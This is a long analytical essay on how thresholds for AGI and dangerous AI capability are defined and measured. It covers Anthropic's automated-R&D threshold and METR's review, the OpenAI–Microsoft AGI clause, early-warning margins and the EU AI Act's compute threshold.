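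Other AI pioneers still think something is missing. Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than a person needs, whereas today's models take in most of the internet. Ben Goertzel says Astra helps him work faster but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. He also calls the human level "an arbitrary point", which is a good reason not to expect anything special to happen when a system passes it.

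A few researchers would drop the single threshold. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI will keep combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, so no single scale can describe it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and says that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning unless it specifies the tasks, how much each one counts, and the resources allowed. That seems too strict as a general rule, since people call each other intelligent without such a list, but it is reasonable to expect one from anyone who announces a date for AGI.

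### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

Many AI researchers feel that sceptics will never accept any achievement. A Scientific American article quotes a friend of its writer as saying that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability once thought uniquely human, people dismiss it as a mechanical skill so that humans can stay special.

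Sceptics answer that the old tests were poor proxies. People cared about chess because they thought it required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. After that, it would have been foolish to keep using chess as the threshold. Scientists likewise revise their instruments when they find that a reading has another cause.

Both sides can be right about different cases. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the test was supposed to predict. If people expected a champion chess program to hold a conversation, and it can't, they have good reason to drop the test. If a system passes a test and also does the other things people expected to come with it, dropping the test looks much more like an excuse.

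In 1995, someone imagining a machine that could pass the Turing test would probably have expected it to write essays, translate, program and explain science. Today's language models do all of these. The same person would also have expected it to remember last week's conversation and finish a few weeks of office work without supervision, and models still have trouble with both. Passing the test is therefore some evidence of human-level intelligence, but it does not settle whether models have reached it.

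People who believe AGI has arrived can also change the standard for it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse them of replacing a demanding idea of flexibility with benchmark scores. Huang's two announcements are a more obvious example because he gave different reasons each time.

Committing to a test in advance makes it harder for anyone to do this. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten very different tasks and said success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. AGI Society reports that Marcus referred to this list in his response to Huang. The list may be another poor proxy, but if a system completes eight tasks, Marcus will have to explain which of his expectations was wrong.

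Some sceptics would not be persuaded by any score. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, and cites recent criticism of benchmarks in reply to those who see rising scores as counter-evidence. Faulty benchmarks weaken the evidence for AGI, but they can't show that it is impossible.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a large business agreement depended on the same vaguely defined threshold. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to sell its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that those rights were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only published definition of AGI was the sentence in OpenAI's charter about "most economically valuable work".

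This meant OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and the charter's wording was too vague to settle a dispute between them.

Their first remedy was to use money as the measure. According to documents reported in December 2024, under a later agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That figure is far easier for an accountant to apply than the charter, but it is a very poor proxy for intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant system might earn very little in a crowded market.

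In October 2025 the companies turned to expert judgement instead, agreeing that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel did so. Scientific American asked how the experts would decide. The published terms specified no test, and the panel's members could easily have split along the same lines as the contributors to *Nature*.

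The panel never had to rule on an announced case. Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition and procedure were unchanged, but they replaced the arrangement on 27 April. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032, and OpenAI's payments, capped at a fixed total, continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and The Decoder conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

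Brockman said "we're there" a little over four months later. Under the old terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and the panel's agreement would have ended Microsoft's share of the revenue. His statement did not affect the payments under the new terms, because the companies had tied them to dates and sums of money, which they can check without agreeing on what AGI means.

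## Can a threshold be crossed before anyone notices?

OpenAI once expected a moment when everyone would recognise AGI, but according to Greg Brockman it never came. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no single event would make people agree that AGI was near, and that many would still think it was decades away shortly before somebody built it.

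### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky starts with a psychology experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968). Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. If students in groups behaved the same way, at least one in a group of three would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). But in five of eight such groups nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

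People in a group check whether the others look worried, and the others look calm because they are checking too. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it learns at once that it is acceptable to leave, even though smoke is often better evidence of a fire. He thinks AI progress produces plenty of warning signs but no equivalent of the alarm, because people can always say that the latest achievement isn't the real thing.

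Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far off it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he ran the first one.

These stories show that experts can be badly wrong, but they are poor evidence that experts usually predict technologies will arrive later than they do. Yudkowsky chose them knowing how they ended, and someone else could list technologies that experts expected too early, such as fusion power. The argument about group behaviour is stronger, and it means that even a good measurement might not prompt a response, since people may wait for others to react first.

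### How wide is the human range?

Observers might have little time to react even if they noticed. Yudkowsky, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), placed the village idiot and Einstein on a line of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees. The two humans are almost in the same place on it because their brains have nearly the same design, though people tend to picture them as opposite ends of the line. An AI that improved steadily along the longer line would spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it quickly.

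The picture assumes a scale with meaningful distances from mouse to Einstein, and nobody has one. But calendar time has known units, so the speed of a crossing can be checked directly. AI Impacts, a group that studies long-run trends in AI, looked up how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks:

| Task | Range | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | Beginner to better than any human | 49 years |
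| **Draughts** | Beginner to better than any human | 38 years |
| **Go** | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| **Recognising images (ImageNet)** | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The board games are evidence that machines don't always cross the human range quickly, but they can still cross the upper part of it fast. A chess beginner might have a rating of about 800 and a world champion about 2,800. If ratings had risen evenly over the 49 years, the last 300 points, roughly from grandmaster to champion, would have taken about seven years. In fact, the computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and its successor Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov nine years later.

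The argument was about general intelligence, though, so language models are a closer test than chess programs, which had only one skill. In 2022 a GPT-3 model failed more than half of the school word problems in GSM8K, even with a better prompt. By 2026 AI had solved research problems that had been open for decades, a rapid advance, at least on problems with checkable answers. The same models still struggle with office work that many people can do, so there was no single threshold to watch for.

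People can also miss a slow crossing if nobody publishes the scores. Chess programs played rated games in public, but AI companies do much of their most important work on models that outsiders have never used.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for this kind of hidden progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to signs of dangerous capability. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. If that happens, each generation of models arrives sooner and helps build the next, leaving less time to check that any of them is safe.

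*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no Claude model seems close to doing. The second is a doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve. Under the policy, this means one year brings the progress "one would see in two years at baseline".

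To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automated research, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. The threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" such a doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

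Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model in which better software and more training compute (the computing power used to train a model) each contribute one unit of progress in a normal year. To double the total from two units to four without extra growth in compute, software has to contribute three.

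Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling software progress through work alone requires nine times as much work (3²). Under less demanding assumptions, Cotra estimates that it requires four times as much. She thinks the figure may now be about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and a faster pace uses them up sooner.

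These estimates depend heavily on the model, but they show why productivity is a misleading proxy. A company could truthfully say that AI had tripled its researchers' productivity and still be well short of the threshold.

### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had reached their ceiling by then. The tests could no longer measure how much better the newest models were, so Anthropic had to rely on less direct signs.

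Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and that AI had made research significantly faster. But Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, which it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

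"Less than 2" is a correct description of 1.97, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because the estimate is uncertain. If its standard error is 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above two, yet the public wording suggests that the company hadn't reached that threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

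"Plausible" is weaker than it may sound. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The review came out of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal test scores, training records and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

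Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

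That interval is too wide to show whether the threshold was crossed. If we treat it as a lopsided bell curve around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that scores were really rising more than twice as fast. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to construct the index.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. This was the team's rough personal estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

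The interviews show how AI might be helping. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but the agreement is weak evidence because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

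### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors and show other laboratories how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger that METR was studying. But because of the redactions, outsiders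 can't tell whether the hidden evidence is as strong as METR thinks.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It had sole control over its conclusions and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some weaknesses that METR disclosed. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

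### A steeper line or a single jump?

The strongest objection to the published scores comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, as reported in a podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

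Some simplified numbers show how a jump can look like acceleration. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 29 in the latest year:

| Explanation | Steady progress | One-off jump | Total for the year | Expected next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steeper line** | 29 | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| **Jump and a smaller speed-up** | 21 | 8 | 29 | 21 |

On the first explanation, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. On the second, it is 1.4 times as fast, and the next year will look slower unless there is another jump. One year's total isn't enough to tell which is right, but scores from during the year can help, because a jump comes with one model while a steeper line continues through later models.

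METR had scores for three such models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the study's codenames for them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a step at Mythos with no other change in the rate. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

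A jump and a lasting acceleration could both have happened. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and allows the slope to change as well. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times when the acceleration started ten weeks later to give researchers time to use the new model. These are quick refits of a published graph, but they fit the points quite well.

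METR's finding about compute seems to answer Ord, since steady growth leaves less room for an exceptional training run. But dprkay points out that METR may only have meant that compute growth didn't speed up over the period as a whole. Mythos could still have had an unusually large amount of compute compared with the Opus models released around the same time. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, though leaked information had described Mythos as part of a new, larger tier.

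Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. According to 80,000 Hours, the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair defence of METR, but it can't persuade someone who wants to see the evidence. From the public evidence alone, a speed-up of between 1.4 and 1.9 times seems more likely than either no change or a clear doubling.

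### Which index?

METR's result also depends on how the index sets its units. When METR changed the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours emphasises that almost every version still gave a speed-up near two. The extreme figures may therefore be unlikely, but the scores alone don't rule them out.

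AECI scores also aren't directly comparable with those of the public index, because few benchmarks connect the two. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic.

The same model can look quite different on different capability scales. Benjamin Todd discusses a chart on which Mythos was in line with the existing trend, while Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. One of his readers objected that both charts used Anthropic's scores, which Ramez Naam had converted to the public scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. If so, the conversion alone made a large leap look like ordinary progress.

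The scores could be biased in either direction. Anthropic may train its models more heavily for the skills its internal benchmarks test, which would inflate the scores. METR raises the opposite possibility, that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. For example, mathematics scores rose hardly any faster while AI was solving famous problems.

### Faster than what?

The choice of baseline matters as much as the index. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Ord got the same figure in a different way. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

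In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a specific version of the first explanation. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began large-scale training of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same change happening a year later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best scores across all companies began rising 90% faster in April 2024, a speedup close to METR's figure for Anthropic.

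Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI doing research, since the models of that time weren't good enough. If Anthropic was only catching up, even a real doubling of progress would not have met its threshold, which requires automation to be the cause. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up. But it also believed that AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace, and METR reached a similar view.

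This makes the first of the policy's two comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times its old rate, and the current pace is only 1.67 times that (2 / 1.2). Anthropic has therefore reached the threshold if the baseline is the earlier period, but not if it is what the company would now manage without AI. The 80% figure is far too rough to settle the matter, and the requirement that automation explain only "a substantial part" of the doubling suggests a less strict reading. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the policy and METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

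### Four statements in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks in a prospectus filed with the US securities regulator. Zinner compared the versions. Together with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document published with a model), they show how the company's account changed:

| Date (2026) | Document | What Anthropic stated |
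|---|---|---|
| **26 October** | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| **2 November** | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| **9 November** | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| **10 November** | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

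METR's two reports came out on 5 November, between the second and third of these documents. In the last one, Anthropic says it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed an earlier line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The first was about one model and the second was about where the company's research was heading, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects.

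Benchmark scores lag behind research progress, because a company has to do the research and train a model before it can test the result. By the time several models show a steeper trend, the research will have sped up months earlier. A company that waited for that trend as proof would apply its safeguards late.

But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them.

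### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had reported a different result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but it attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

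This is evidence against the idea that heavy use of AI automatically doubles the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because the two companies use different internal indices and may use AI differently in research. Google DeepMind may also have started from a faster baseline, in which case the same current pace would look like a smaller acceleration.

The company's position doesn't seem entirely settled either. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. AI can be a major factor without visibly changing the trend, for instance if it makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

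Naam also uses company data to argue that AI does far worse on real research than benchmarks suggest. But his data come from Google and OpenAI, and he says he uses little or nothing from Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable figures. His evidence is reason to doubt that a doubling on well-specified tasks means a doubling in everything else, but it can't show whether Anthropic's scores have started rising faster.

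### Unnoticed or uncertain?

The acceleration went unnoticed for a while. METR dates it to October 2025, and Anthropic admits it recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards. Noisy scores make some delay unavoidable. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles, models gain an extra 1.25 points a month. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a typical leading model, is nearly seven points wide, so the extra gain would take more than five months to exceed it. Several models together could reveal the change sooner, but a company releases only a few in that time.

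There were earlier signs, but they were hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Mythos had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Later that spring, each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code as before. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic took this as a sign of acceleration, but said that the increase in code almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

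The doubters seem to have missed a real change, though they had good reasons for doubt, since self-reports and lines of code are poor proxies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Mowshowitz, and after METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong.

By July Anthropic had measured the pace, found it close to the threshold and told METR privately that it might be over. Closer attention wouldn't have settled whether it was, because the answer depended on the index, the baseline and how to treat one large training run. If the threshold had been crossed, the crossing was missed even though Anthropic knew it was possible.

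The public, however, learned from the August report only that the factor was below two, and did not learn how close it was until November. It could not have noticed the later internal models.

The November determination did not work much like Yudkowsky's fire alarm either. An alarm is effective because everyone hears it at once and knows that others have heard it. Anthropic announced in the second amendment to a prospectus that it had met the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

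## How can a threshold be set so that it misleads less?

Anthropic's policy allowed the company to act on a forecast before any of its models had met the threshold. Anyone who tests AI systems at intervals needs such a forecast, because a model can gain a dangerous ability between tests. The usual method is to leave a margin by setting an early-warning threshold well below the level that matters.

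### How low the alarm must be

The margin depends on how fast the measure grows and how often the company tests. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, a time horizon can grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6)).

If a model became dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, the threshold would have to be 12.6 hours or less, because a model that measures 13 hours today could reach 41 hours before the next test.

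Measurement error pushes the alarm lower still. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a test might read 2.3 times too low, the alarm level has to be divided by 2.3 as well:

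| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Alarm, exact measurement | Alarm, readings up to 2.3 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 3.2 times | 12.6 hours | 5.5 hours |
| **3 months** | 1.8 times | 22.4 hours | 9.8 hours |
| **1 month** | 1.2 times | 33.0 hours | 14.3 hours |

Testing more often helps a lot at first. Once tests are monthly, measurement error takes up more of the margin than capability growth between tests does, so measuring more accurately helps more than testing even more often.

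These margins leave no time to respond. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have extra security and monitoring ready by the time it reaches its acceleration threshold. Such work can take months. If it takes two months, a company that tests twice a year has to allow for eight months of growth, a factor of 4.7. Growth may also speed up. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 5.3 in half a year, and a margin based on the old rate would be too small.

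The error factor can exceed 2.3. The upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy".

Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a margin of this kind. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to go off if a model might reach a critical capability before the next risk assessment. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company a score of only 10% for how often it tests, because the framework doesn't specify the size of its "safety buffer" or what determines the testing schedule. Without these details, outsiders can't work out whether the margin is large enough.

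### Tests that find only part of the danger

The quality of the tests matters too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat a test result as a lower bound, since a model can do at least what it did in the test and perhaps more. If the tests cover the range above the line evenly, their model gives

$$P(\text{crossing detected}) = 1 - e^{-rd}$$

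where d is how far the AI system has gone past the line and r is how sensitive the tests are in that range. Suppose d is in doublings and r is 1. The chance of detection is zero at the line itself, 63% one doubling later and 86% after two. An alarm placed exactly at the dangerous level will therefore always go off late.

The six-month margin is 1.67 doublings. With r at 1, an alarm set that far below the dangerous level has an 81% chance of going off in time, and doubling the tests' sensitivity raises this to 96%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Their model assumes that all dangers lie on one scale, which is doubtful, but the point about late detection doesn't depend on that assumption.

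### What the margin costs

A low threshold produces false alarms. At the recent rate, models' horizons take about ten months to grow from a threshold of 5.5 hours to the dangerous level of 40. A company that releases a model every two months could therefore restrict about five harmless models before the first dangerous one. If the test result is 2.3 times too high, the alarm will go off at a true horizon of 2.4 hours, more than 14 months before models reach 40 hours.

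How much this matters depends on what the alarm triggers. A ten-month delay to every release would be extremely expensive, and the company would be tempted to raise the threshold. If the alarm only triggers a closer examination, that might take a few weeks of staff time. The company could then apply the expensive safeguards only if the examination didn't clear the model.

The second test has to provide new information, though, or it will mislead in the same way as the first. It might use a better harness, since GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when it could keep its reasoning. Or specialists could try to carry out the dangerous task with the model's help.

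### Who has to prove what

Even a careful second test can leave doubt. Suppose the evidence suggests a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company can release the model without safeguards if they apply only once someone proves that the model is dangerous, but not if the company must first prove that it is safe.

Neither rule is right in every case. Safeguards that work are worth their cost if

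$$p \times \text{harm of a missed crossing} > \text{cost of the safeguards}$$

where p is the chance that the capability is there. If a missed crossing would do 50 times as much harm as the safeguards cost, they are worthwhile whenever p is above 2%. For weapons of mass destruction the ratio is probably much higher, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company.

Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for a model that could substantially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models in internal tests, and Anthropic could not clearly rule out the risk. It therefore added filters for weapons-related content,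 better detection of attempts to get around them, and stronger security against theft. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action" and could have relaxed the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticises the release. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and include "warning sign evaluations" to show when a model was getting close. By May 2025 its policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those evaluations. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its board has to approve such changes. The criticism has substance, because the missing evaluations were meant to give early warning of the next threshold. "Quietly" is a little unfair, though, since the company had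 published a marked-up version of the policy that discussed the change.

Obsolete also objects that Anthropic judges its own compliance and faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. Putting the burden of proof on a company reduces the chance that a model crosses a threshold unnoticed only if someone outside the company can check what it accepts as proof.

A rule that applies safeguards unless a test rules out danger also becomes less useful once models reach the test's ceiling. The test can't then be used to rule out danger for any new model, so they all trigger the safeguards, and the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. This is tolerable if the safeguards are filters that affect few customers, but much less so if they stop a release.

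Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that neither AI development nor regulation should wait until risk management is mature, which he thinks could take decades. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wants companies to adopt rough thresholds now and revise them often. That seems sensible while nobody knows where the right threshold is, but a company that can revise a threshold can also loosen it just as a model approaches it. One remedy would be to let companies tighten a threshold at once but loosen it only after publishing their reasons and waiting some months.

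### Training compute as a legal line

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability, which doesn't require a capability test. A general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and so as posing a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

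Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Training takes about six operations per token for each adjustable value in the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion values and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit.

Compute appealed to lawmakers because it is known early, it is hard to dispute, and more of it has usually meant a more capable model. When negotiators agreed on the threshold in late 2023, very few models besides GPT-4 were thought to exceed it, so smaller companies had little reason to fear it.

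Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, set out the main objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model more than 20 times its size. Better data, further training and more thinking time can all make a model more capable with little or no extra compute in the main training run. Cohere had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but later models supported her argument.

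DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, only a third of the limit. With some extra training it became DeepSeek-R1, which in January 2025 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the capable models and catches more of the ordinary ones. Researchers including staff of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that needed 10^25 operations in late 2023 would have needed an eighth as much two years later. Companies' training runs were also growing, so more ordinary models exceeded the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above it.

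In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely. The Act partly works this way. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives compute a larger role, as the trigger for pausing AI development. It argues that capability tests can't find dangers nobody has thought of, but can help to adjust the compute threshold over time.

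Compute is useful as a first filter because it identifies models before anyone has tested them, which makes a model less likely to cross a capability threshold unnoticed because nobody checked. It still misses capable models trained with relatively little compute, such as DeepSeek-R1. Raising the compute threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of these models.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the threshold at 10^25 operations. The duties took effect that August, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same figure to define the models it covers.

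### Matching abilities to tasks

Measuring a model by compute reduces it to one number, as an average benchmark score does. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a way to assess abilities separately. They wrote 18 scales, each with levels from 0 to 5, for the demands a question makes, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. They then had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

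The researchers looked at how often 15 language models succeeded as each demand increased. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing this profile with the demands of a new task gives a prediction. Here is a made-up example with three scales:

| | Logic | Subject knowledge | Judging its own certainty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's ability** | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
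| **Demands of task A** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| **Demands of task B** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |

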